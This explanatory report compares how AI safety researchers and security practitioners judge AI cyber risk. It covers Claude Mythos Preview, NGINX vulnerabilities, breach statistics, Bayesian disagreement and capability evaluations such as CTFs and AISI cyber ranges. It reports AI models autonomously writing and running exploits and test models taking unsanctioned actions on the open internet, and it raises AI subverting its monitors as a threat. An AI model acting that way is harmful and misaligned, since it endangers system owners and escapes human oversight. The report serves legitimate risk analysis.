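# How AI safety researchers and security practitioners disagree about AI cyber risk

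## The two groups and the four questions they disagree about

AI cyber risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will make attacks on computer systems more frequent or more damaging. People can use AI models to break into systems, and an AI system can also do so when nobody asked it to. Two professional groups follow the risk closely and often draw different conclusions from the same facts. AI safety researchers, who study severe dangers from advanced AI, tend to look at what the newest models can do in controlled tests and how fast the results improve. Security practitioners, who defend, test or investigate computer systems, tend to look first at what attackers do and whether any of it is new.

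The disagreement became widely known in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding software flaws for general release. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger. A month later, Reuters reported in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that security professionals were less alarmed, and that some thought the wider response was overblown.

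### Who is in each group

AI safety researchers work at the companies that build the largest models, at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and at universities. Their job is to prevent disasters that mostly have not happened yet. *AI security*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists several: a hostile state steals a model and attacks with it, terrorists trick a model into designing a virus, or an AI system quietly subverts the software meant to monitor it. Because most of these disasters have no past cases to count, the researchers rely on tests and trends. They read research papers, the safety documents that AI companies publish alongside their models, and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

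Security practitioners have a wider range of jobs. An incident responder reconstructs break-ins, a penetration tester breaks into a client's network with permission, a threat analyst tracks criminal and state hacking groups, and a software maintainer repairs code that thousands of companies may depend on. Banks, hospitals, security vendors and intelligence agencies employ them, mostly to prevent the kinds of attack that other organisations have recently suffered, such as theft of customer data or ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. They already have many such dangers to deal with, which limits the attention they can give a new one. Many are also responsible for compliance with data protection rules. They read official advisories, vendors' threat reports and specialist blogs, and they have their own conferences.

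The security group is also far larger. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reports that about 5.5 million people work in cybersecurity, citing a 2024 study by the professional body ISC2. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced the protection of AI infrastructure against the gravest risks, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 full-time jobs. Chaver described the inquiry as relatively shallow, and it covered only one part of AI safety. Still, most security practitioners could go through a whole career without working with an AI safety researcher. This separation also hurts AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience and that some do not notice when their ideas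 overlap with existing security work.

### What each group means by "AI security"

Practitioners who talk about AI security usually mean protecting the AI tools their employer has bought, keeping confidential data out of them, meeting regulators' requirements for them, or using AI to attack and defend networks. In its guide, 80,000 Hours instead uses the term for guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, containing AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, and checking that companies and states keep their agreements about AI. It sets aside jobs that amount to conventional cybersecurity with AI tools, because that work, though useful, already gets far more attention.

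Chaver starts from the classical definition of security, protecting information systems against unauthorised use, and derives three tasks from it: securing AI against people, securing computers against AI, and responding to AI's hacking abilities. Chaver thinks the third already has the most mainstream awareness and money, while hardly anyone outside AI safety is likely to work on rogue AI. The two groups therefore meet most often when working on hacking with AI, which each approaches with its own habits.

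Governments have given "AI security" a further meaning. Chaver remarks that policy circles now use the term in place of "AI safety". The clearest example is the UK, which founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute less than a year and a half later. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, interpreted the new name as a shift from building reliable and ethical systems towards fighting AI-based crime and security threats. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, warned that scrutiny in the name of security might be superficial and allow systems into use before they were ready.

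*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two fields by intention, with safety covering unintended failures of a system and security covering deliberate attacks. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, gives nearly the same rule in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). He assigns misbehaviour under harmless input to safety and misbehaviour under malicious input to security, and he admits that the border is blurry. It is especially blurry for hacking. Under this rule, a criminal directing a model to break into a hospital is a security matter, while a model that escapes its test environment and breaks into the same hospital is a safety matter, even though the hospital's incident responder may find much the same traces on the same machines.

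The two groups consider harm in opposite directions, and this matters more for the dispute than their difference about intention. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that safety frameworks examine the harm a system may do to the world around it, whereas threat modelling, the security profession's method, protects a system from the world around it. A threat model, as Rescorla defines it, describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. An AI safety researcher who studies a model's hacking skill therefore starts with the model and asks what damage could follow. A practitioner who defends a hospital starts with the hospital and its likely attackers, and treats the model as one more tool that some of them may use.

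Even people who begin with the model can disagree about which danger it presents. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a warning about humans losing control of AI, whereas most headlines had focused on how it could help hackers.

### The basic terms, and one flaw in a web server

A web server is the program that responds to a browser's request for a page. NGINX, the most widely deployed web server, had a serious flaw in 2026. This section uses that flaw to explain the terms both groups use.

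A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. DepthFirst, an AI security firm, discovered this one, according to CPO Magazine. It had gone unnoticed in the code for about 18 years, according to *CVE-2026-42945*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. Anyone who had found it during those years and kept quiet would have held a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and for which no fix exists. Now that the flaw has been disclosed, it is no longer a zero-day, and it has a *CVE* number, CVE-2026-42945, which is the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. A count of CVEs is therefore a count of known flaws rather than of attacks.

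An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. One vulnerability can have an easy exploit and a hard one. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)* explains that an attacker can reliably use the NGINX flaw to knock a server out of service and can potentially use it to run their own commands on the server, which is far worse. CPO Magazine described an attack through the flaw as hard to carry out. About a week after the disclosure, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, revealed that attackers had begun to exploit it, and the flaw became a *known exploited vulnerability*. A company that runs NGINX would then look for *indicators of compromise*, such as the internet address that hostile requests came from or the fingerprint of a file that the intruders left behind.

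The time between a fix and an attack can be even shorter. A published fix shows the public where the flaw was. In February 2026, the security firm Calif found another NGINX flaw with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), the firm reported the flaw on 10 March, and the fix and the CVE number came out on 24 March. That same day, an automated AI tool that monitors published fixes used the change to produce code that crashed servers without the fix, so defenders had no head start.

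*Uplift* is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools already available. Suppose a criminal with ordinary tools could attack unpatched NGINX servers eight days after a vulnerability is disclosed, and a model cuts the wait to two days. The uplift is six days. If the criminal could not have carried out the attack without the model, the uplift is the entire attack. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, which nobody observes outside an experiment.

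An *agent* is an AI model that uses connected tools to carry out a task over many steps. In Rescorla's description, software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model selects a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task as complete. A chatbot can explain the NGINX flaw, whereas an agent can search a company's servers for it and, with the wrong instructions or tools, exploit it.

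### Four questions

Much of the argument about AI and hacking runs together four questions that need different evidence.

1. Capability: can models do it? A controlled test can answer this, within the limits of the test. Calif's work shows that people and a model together can find a real flaw in NGINX.
2. Use: do attackers use models for it? Only investigation of real attacks can answer this. Garrity's finding established that attackers were exploiting the disclosed flaw. Whether a model helped them is a separate matter, and a log of hostile requests seldom settles it.
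3. Harm: does that use increase the damage? This takes an estimate of what the same attackers would have done anyway.
4. Novelty: is the result new? Here the comparison is with history, and attackers were racing defenders to freshly disclosed flaws in web servers long before language models existed.

A person can consistently answer yes to the capability question and no, or not yet, to all the others. Isaac Evans, the founder and chief executive of the software security firm Semgrep, came close to doing so in May 2026. He told Reuters that Mythos was "a real technical advance", but that the response to it went beyond what anyone knew about how such capabilities would carry over to the field. He attributed the problem to communication: "I think there’s a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers." Evans was talking about policymakers, though people now quote the remark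 as a verdict on AI safety.

Others quoted in the same Reuters report had different doubts. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official now at the security firm Halcyon, said that adversaries had become very good without AI, that ransomware attacks were happening in under an hour, and that most threats still did not rely on AI at all. Her doubts concern use and harm. An unnamed vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos disputed the novelty, saying that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could deal with for months if not years. Yet this researcher also thought that the model had lowered the barrier to entry, because it found more bugs with less careful instructions, and saw a real danger in organisations being unable to check and repair so many newly found flaws.

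The journalist Reed Albergotti, who belongs to neither profession, took a similar position in *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (2026). He accepts that AI makes attackers more capable but expects little extra harm, and compares them to bike thieves with better lock cutters. The street is already full of bikes with poor locks or none, he argues, so thefts will rise only marginally. The comparison depends on thieves having more easy targets than they can use. It would fail if the best-locked bikes were worth far more than the rest, or if the cutters became cheap enough to bring in many new thieves.

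Speakers at a London conference in 2026 addressed both the capability question and the use question. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reported that Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the AI Security Institute, described a model that had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. His institute estimated that the same work would take a skilled professional 20 hours. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of cybercrime forums from 2022 to the end of 2025, in which most of the members who discussed AI tools lacked the skill to commit crimes with them effectively. Both accounts can be true. The disagreement is about whether the forum members of 2025 are a guide to those of 2027, once something like Beaumont's system is cheap and needs little skill to run. The evidence on use had already begun to change.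 Reuters noted that on 11 May Google had announced what it called the first detected case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, with plans to exploit it on a mass scale.

Evans thought governments had acted ahead of the evidence. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, made the opposite complaint. He described a "governance gap" to Fortune (2026), in which AI was entering offensive cyber operations faster than policymakers could write rules for it.

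### People who cross the line

Beaumont has ties to both groups. He was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, before he took over the institute in the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw his appointment as a move towards security and defence and away from safety. At the London conference, though, he sounded much like a safety researcher when he said that nobody yet fully knew how to make such systems act as intended or how to guarantee human control over them. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a longstanding government adviser on technology, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

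Some people on the security side were alarmed too. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts were divided within days of the announcement. In a May 2026 lecture, Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, said that the latest AI was rapidly exposing fault lines in technologies society relies on, and that she now gave her agency's familiar cybersecurity advice "with utmost urgency", according to LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*. Ollie Whitehouse is chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on defence. In August, after AI models under test had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, he called the incidents a serious reminder of the risks and said that detection after the fact would not be enough. In the same short statement,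 he referred readers to established security fundamentals.

The expected roles are reversed on one central question, whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Rescorla, the security engineer, wrote in July 2026 that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on catastrophic AI risk, is less sure. It says the answer is unclear and calls the precise risks from the public version of Mythos disputed.

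Practitioners also have long-standing disagreements among themselves, so a vendor's chief executive does not necessarily speak for the people who find the bugs. Cris Thomas, who testified to the US Congress in 1998 with other members of the hacker collective L0pht, now works at Semgrep, as Evans does. He told IT Brew, for *How Semgrep's Cris Thomas sees the industry-hacker divide*, that some security companies still avoid the hacker community because the word "hacker" frightens them.

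By October 2026 the British government had the two professions working on the same problems. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute would jointly develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, set up an AI threat assessment centre that draws on both bodies and the National Crime Agency. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, told the centre to separate real risk from exaggeration, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad.

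## What each group expects before it sees the evidence

Anyone trying to separate real risk from exaggeration already has some idea of which is more likely. AI safety researchers and security practitioners each base that expectation on an argument that a reader can check before looking at any particular test or break-in.

### The argument from rising capability

AI safety researchers argue that models keep getting better at hacking. In their view, this skill comes with general programming skill, so a company that wants to sell a good coding model can hardly leave it out. The researchers expect access to then spread from a handful of companies to everyone else, and they think the worst uses would do enough damage to deserve preparation even if they are unlikely.

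The upward trend in AI's cyber capabilities is fairly well established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found AI capabilities progressing, though unevenly, across all tasks relevant to cyber offence, and researchers who measure the pace report capabilities doubling within months. The trend has lasted through several generations of models from competing companies, which gives some reason to expect the next generation to continue it. A researcher who thinks this way is not much reassured when today's model fails a test. Statistics about real attacks also arrive late, because investigators have to find the intrusions and compile the cases, and by then a better model may be on sale. Some security veterans reason in the same way. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's long-running blog, Schneier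 on Security, concedes that nobody knows how far AI will improve attack and defence, but still extrapolates a possible series of developments.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known evidence that hacking skill comes with coding skill. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its abilities grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The link is plausible because finding a flaw, like debugging, means reading code and working out what it will do in a case its author never considered. But *CyberGym* (2025), a large test of agents on real vulnerabilities, found its results complementary to those of SWE-bench, a test of ordinary software repair, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. The amount of reasoning also mattered, as GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of the CyberGym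 tasks with minimal reasoning and on 22.0% with high reasoning. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model built for code, which evaluators tested for hacking because strong coding models might automate such work. It did no better than other open models.

Access spreads mainly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the maker can't see how they are used. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a British and American government assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The paper calls the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks "real but narrowing", and warns that Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark. Anthropic also seems to have expected access to spread. According to a forum post, *Excerpts and Notes on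 Mythos Model Card*, the company limited the release of Mythos because other developers would probably make similar models generally available before long, and software makers should use the interval to fix what they could.

Researchers worry most about many systems failing at once. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, an October 2026 newsletter from a non-profit that studies catastrophic AI risks, describes fears of a "hackpocalypse", in which AI-assisted hackers take out large parts of the internet. It describes this happening in a period when many people know about serious flaws and nobody can repair them fast enough. AI adds to the danger by lowering the skill an attacker needs and by letting one attacker work on many targets in parallel. As an invented example, if such an event had a 1% chance of happening in a year and would do as much damage as 100,000 ordinary breaches, its expected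 damage would equal that of 1,000 breaches. A plan that ignored the event because it was unlikely would leave out a large risk.

The argument is weakest where it moves from test results to real harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real attacks. A model that does well when it can read a program's source code may do badly when it cannot, and most tests measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's NCSC has found that current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect when they attack. The argument also needs a premise about defenders, who can use the same models. The forum post interprets Anthropic as expecting defence to win in the long run. The trend in test results cannot show how long the dangerous period before then will last, or how much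 damage attackers will do during it.

### The argument from attackers' costs

Practitioners start from the fact that most attackers want money and have no reason to spend more than they must. Justin Elze's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) makes this argument at length. Elze, who writes for the security consultancy TrustedSec, calls Mythos a real advance and says anyone who pretends otherwise is "coping". But an ordinary ransomware crew can get in by buying stolen passwords, tricking an employee, or using an old flaw in a machine its owner forgot to update, and Elze thinks most organisations are still open to several of these methods. He therefore doubts that newly discovered flaws will become the main problem for most of them.

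Security companies make the same argument more briefly. Root Evidence's *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality* predicts that criminals will keep using a small set of proven flaws, and that AI will change how fast they work but not much about what they do. Many of the break-ins Rapid7 investigates still begin with known, unfixed weaknesses, and the firm says attackers in those cases "don't need sophistication, they need opportunity".

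The largest annual survey of breaches mostly supports them. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the survey's 19 years. Exploited flaws accounted for 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*. Stolen credentials fell to 13% of first steps, but they appeared at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, a password-management company. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploited flaws more to organisations falling behind with their patching than to AI, though they expected new models to make things worse, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) notes. Their data stop in October 2025, half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they don't show the effect of later models.

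Practitioners can add that attackers ignore most flaws. Of all the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, Google saw attackers use only 0.23%, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports 1.4% for the first half of the year, based on evidence from dozens of organisations. That figure is the number of flaws newly known to be in use, including flaws disclosed earlier, divided by the number disclosed in the same months. On either figure, a defender who treats every new flaw as an emergency will waste most of the effort.

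The danger can still grow when attackers exploit only a small and falling share of disclosed flaws. Garrity's figure has nearly halved from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but the number of exploited flaws has kept rising. It grew by 10% over the latest six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. A company defending a network has to deal with these flaws, however many harmless ones other people find. Garrity also warns that exploitation often follows disclosure by months or years, so it is too early to know how many of the newest flaws attackers will exploit.

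### Metasploit and other earlier tools

Many practitioners have seen automation spread hacking skills before. Metasploit, a toolkit maintained by Rapid7, packages exploits so that users can run them without understanding the underlying flaws. Rapid7's *Why the Robot Hackers Aren't Here Yet* (2021) treated automation as an old and essential part of hacking, and noted how quickly new exploits ended up in such tools. Elze recalls the criminal equivalents, exploit kits such as Blackhole and Angler, which people rented to attack web browsers in bulk. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates from its compiled form, was also slow manual labour until tools such as IDA Pro opened it to many more people, according to the essay on Schneier's blog.

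Elze says each wave set off a panic that receded once software makers and businesses changed the systems under attack. Operating systems began to ship with firewalls switched on, and browsers dropped the plug-ins that the exploit kits relied on. Thieves stole customers' card data from the memory of tills at retailers such as Target and Home Depot, until chip cards and better encryption made the method less profitable. Elze expects AI to follow the same course. His precedents are reassuring about the long run, on which he and Anthropic hardly disagree, but they also show that the changes can take years, with many victims in the meantime.

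The comparison is limited because Metasploit runs exploits that people have already written, whereas a model can write new ones. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (November 2026) reported that Google had found a system on an attacker's server that compared web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, all without a person. Google added that the intrusions it was seeing worked the same way as before, but that their speed and scale were new. Attackers still got in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems, as in the Metasploit years, but they needed less work from skilled people.

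That saving bears on the practitioners' weakest assumption, which is that the cheapest method will stay the cheapest. Elze says the flaws that matter are those an attacker can reach at a price he will pay. If AI lowers that price, more flaws matter, and victims who were once too much trouble become worth attacking. Speed also matters more than Root Evidence allows. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), a group of attackers exploited one flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure. The median time organisations took to patch was 32 days in Verizon's previous survey, and it has since grown longer. A company that patched on the 32nd day would have been exposed to that group for four weeks.

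Greg Notch of the security firm Expel is one practitioner who objects. In Expel's *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development*, he grants that high-end exploitation still takes a very sophisticated attacker, but asks what would happen if that attacker had 100 times as many exploits and a system for using them at scale. He has nation-states in mind, and the economics of ransomware crews are a poor guide to how nation-states behave.

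### Where practitioners' distrust comes from

Most practitioners first encountered "AI" in sales material. Vendors have applied the term to security products for more than a decade, and buyers often found little to justify the label. In *The AI Threat Narrative Is Outrunning Reality*, Kogan describes a paper that claimed AI drove 80% of ransomware. Safe Security, a security company, co-wrote the paper, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted it on its website. Practitioners asked how the paper's data was collected and what counted as "AI-driven", and got no clear answer. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, called the claim baseless, and the paper disappeared from the site. Kogan writes for a company that sells security training, so he also has a product to promote. He was right to distrust the 80% figure, but in the same article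 he claimed that AI systems could not chain complex actions together without breaking down. The 32-step attack that Adam Beaumont described in London and the server that Google found are both counterexamples.

Older practitioners also remember the warnings about cyberwar. In *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tom Johansmeyer compares them to current warnings about AI. Two analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming. Nearly 20 years later, the scholar Thomas Rid replied that it had never happened and probably never would. Johansmeyer argues that Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine have since achieved less than some expected, yet people fear cyberwar as much as ever. He finds the same tone in discussions of AI, which he says use "could" and "may" in place of evidence, and he names the Center for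 AI Safety among those raising the alarm. He thinks this fear draws attention and money away from dangers that already hurt people.

Johansmeyer's history is a good reason to ask people alarmed about AI cyber risk for actual cases, but it gives little reason to expect that none will turn up. Anyone who forecasts the effects of a new technology has to say "could", whether or not the forecast is right. Johansmeyer also wrote before nearly all the evidence from 2026 appeared.

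The security industry's own conduct is a third source of distrust. Vendors usually disclose their own breaches only when they have to, and they often want a confidentiality agreement before sharing details of attacks. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, says this conduct gave practitioners good reason to be cynical. The piece responds to the scorn that met some AI companies' reports of misuse, including Anthropic's November 2025 account of a spying campaign.

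Forrester nevertheless thinks that the cynicism does harm, because it "creates blind spots". Only the company that runs a model can see what attackers type into it, so a security team that dismisses the company's reports as advertising loses information it cannot get elsewhere. Forrester grants that the reports are also marketing, meant to show customers that the company caught the misuse and stopped it. It advises security chiefs to use them as "ammo" when they ask their boards for a larger budget, which is unlikely to reduce suspicion that AI threats are a sales technique. But a self-serving report can still be accurate, so a careful reader should decide how much to trust it instead of dismissing it outright.

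### What a mistake costs

Two people who agree on the probability of an attack can still disagree about what to do. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. If a weekend of emergency patching costs a company £20,000 and is sure to prevent a £200,000 breach, it is worth doing when the chance of a breach is above 10%. If an official could spend the same £20,000 to prevent a disaster that would cost the country £200 million, the threshold is 0.01%. At a probability of 5%, the official should act and the company should not, and a listener could easily mistake this for a disagreement about the facts.

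The calculation understates the harm from the company's false alarms if its security team has a fixed number of hours, because time spent on flaws that nobody will exploit leaves less time for flaws that attackers will use. AI has made false alarms easy to produce. After developers repaired two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and the security community had to check each of them, according to Help Net Security's report on Google's findings. In 2025, AI-generated code already made up much of the growth in published exploits, and a lot of it did not work, according to VulnCheck findings reported by CIO Dive.

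Researchers concerned with catastrophe consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes money and patience, while a disaster may be impossible to undo. But anyone who acts on every danger with a probability above 0.01% will act on almost everything and soon run out of money. False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings that are justified, as the history of cyberwar warnings suggests. Researchers who rely on low thresholds therefore need good estimates of small probabilities, which are hard to obtain for events that have never happened.

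The practitioner's calculation is also incomplete, because a company counts its own losses but seldom those of its customers or neighbours. If thousands of companies each sensibly decide to put off fixing flaws that are unlikely to be exploited, an attacker who can reach all of them at once will find those flaws unfixed across a whole country.

### How the same report can drive two people apart

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can separate what people believed beforehand from how much they trust a source. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the hypothesis is that AI already materially increases the number of serious intrusions. An AI company then publishes a report that attackers used its model in a major break-in.

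In its simplest form, the rule works with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing such a report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A safety researcher might put these chances at 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5. A practitioner who thinks the company would find something dramatic to publish either way might put them at 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5.

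Suppose the researcher starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the practitioner at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The report moves the researcher to 5 to 1, which is 83%, and the practitioner to 1.5 to 9, which is 14%. Both are now more convinced, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 69. The table also shows the two mixed cases.

| Belief before the report | Belief after it, with a ratio of 1.5 | Belief after it, with a ratio of 5 |
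|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

If the practitioner came to trust the company as much as the researcher does, the practitioner's belief would rise from 14% to 36%. That would close 21 points of the 69-point gap, and the remaining 48 come from their different starting beliefs. Matching the starting beliefs first and trust second changes the split only slightly, to 46 points for starting beliefs and 23 for trust. In this example, about two thirds of the disagreement existed before anybody read the report, so persuading practitioners that AI companies are honest would remove only about a third of it.

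More reports would raise the practitioner's estimate further if they were independent. With a ratio of 1.5 for each report, the practitioner would need six to pass 50%, and with a ratio of 5, two. Six reports from one company are not independent, because anything that led the company to exaggerate in one may have affected the others. A practitioner can therefore reasonably give more weight to one outside investigation, or to indicators of compromise that defenders can check on their own machines, than to a series of announcements by the same company.

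The researcher and the practitioner may not need to agree on the probability of harm before they act. Even at 14%, a precaution that would reliably prevent the harm is worth buying if it costs less than about a seventh of the loss the harm would cause. Both would pay for a precaution that costs a twentieth of that loss, but they would disagree about one that costs half.

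## Capability evaluations: what the tests measure and leave out

AI safety researchers base much of what they expect about AI and hacking on capability evaluations, in which a tester tells a model to attack a practice target and records how far it gets. The more closely the test resembles a real break-in, the more the results reveal about harm.

### The main designs

Many evaluations in 2023 were graded quizzes. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute skipped quizzes and went straight to hacking challenges that a computer could score, partly because it often has only a short time with a model before its release.

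The usual test is a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, which security practitioners also play competitively. The model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. It passes only if it produces the right flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience they demand, from less than a year at "apprentice" level to typically ten years or more at "expert" level. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

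Other tests require a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, as CyberGym does, and some also require a working exploit. Scores on such tests depend heavily on what information the evaluators provide. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 87% of a set of critical, already disclosed flaws when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. Both conditions occur in practice, since criminals who attack in the days after a disclosure have the description and someone hunting for a zero-day does not.

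A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. It contains several machines, and the model has to move from one to the next, often using something it found on one to get into another.

Puzzle designers plant a weakness for the model to find, as AISI did in its first well-known cyber range. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses in its FrontierCyber suite. It gives the model a goal, such as running code on a particular device. The model may have to find a zero-day to succeed, and some targets may have no way in that anybody could find.

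Siddik warns against comparing scores across these tests, because the tasks, the software around the model and the criteria for success differ. He adds that none of the tests estimates the real-world risk of autonomous attacks.

### GPT-5 against human teams

CTF competitions allow a direct comparison with people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live events for Palisade Research (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025). They pasted the problems into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The organisers wrote new problems for each event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. In ASIS CTF, one of the hardest competitions of 2025, it finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one problem, between teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two.

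In one ASIS problem, contestants had to break a signature scheme using its source code and 19 signed messages. GPT-5 solved it in 35 minutes, and the fastest human team took 25. Only 32 of the human teams solved it, with a median time of almost six hours. Comparing GPT-5 with that median overstates its advantage, because the researchers counted human time from the moment the problem appeared, including any hours a team spent asleep or on other problems.

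Reworr and colleagues claim that AI now outperforms 93% of human experts, but the ranking doesn't support a claim that strong. It included every team that solved at least one problem, and it didn't separate professionals from students. Some of the humans probably had AI help, since the researchers saw at least a quarter of the participants using it at another event. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS competition before it dropped to 25th, so it seems to have solved what it could quickly and then stalled while the best teams kept solving problems.

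In November 2025, the researchers acknowledged a larger limit, writing that AI still needed human guidance to chain single exploits into a complete operation. AISI's ranges test whether AI can do this unaided, and the first full success came five months later.

### The 32-step range

The 32-step attack that Adam Beaumont described in London takes place in a range called "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the model's task as stealing sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. To do this, the model has to map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. AISI grouped the steps into nine milestones, so a run that fails halfway still yields a result. The model has standard penetration-testing tools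 and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

| Model | Date of AISI's report | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had at first credited GPT-5.5 with two completions. Ten runs are too few to rank these models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about another quarter of the time. The average number of steps is more informative. In April, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to CAISI (2026),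 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assessed Kimi K3 with AISI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had in April.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, though AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

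### How a time horizon works

A score out of 32 means little outside the cyber range that produced it. A time horizon puts results on a more general scale, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses this scale for a suite of self-contained hacking tasks. Human experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. Models then attempt the tasks, and the researchers measure how the models' success rate falls as the human time rises.

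The standard approach treats the probability of success as a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h / t)))

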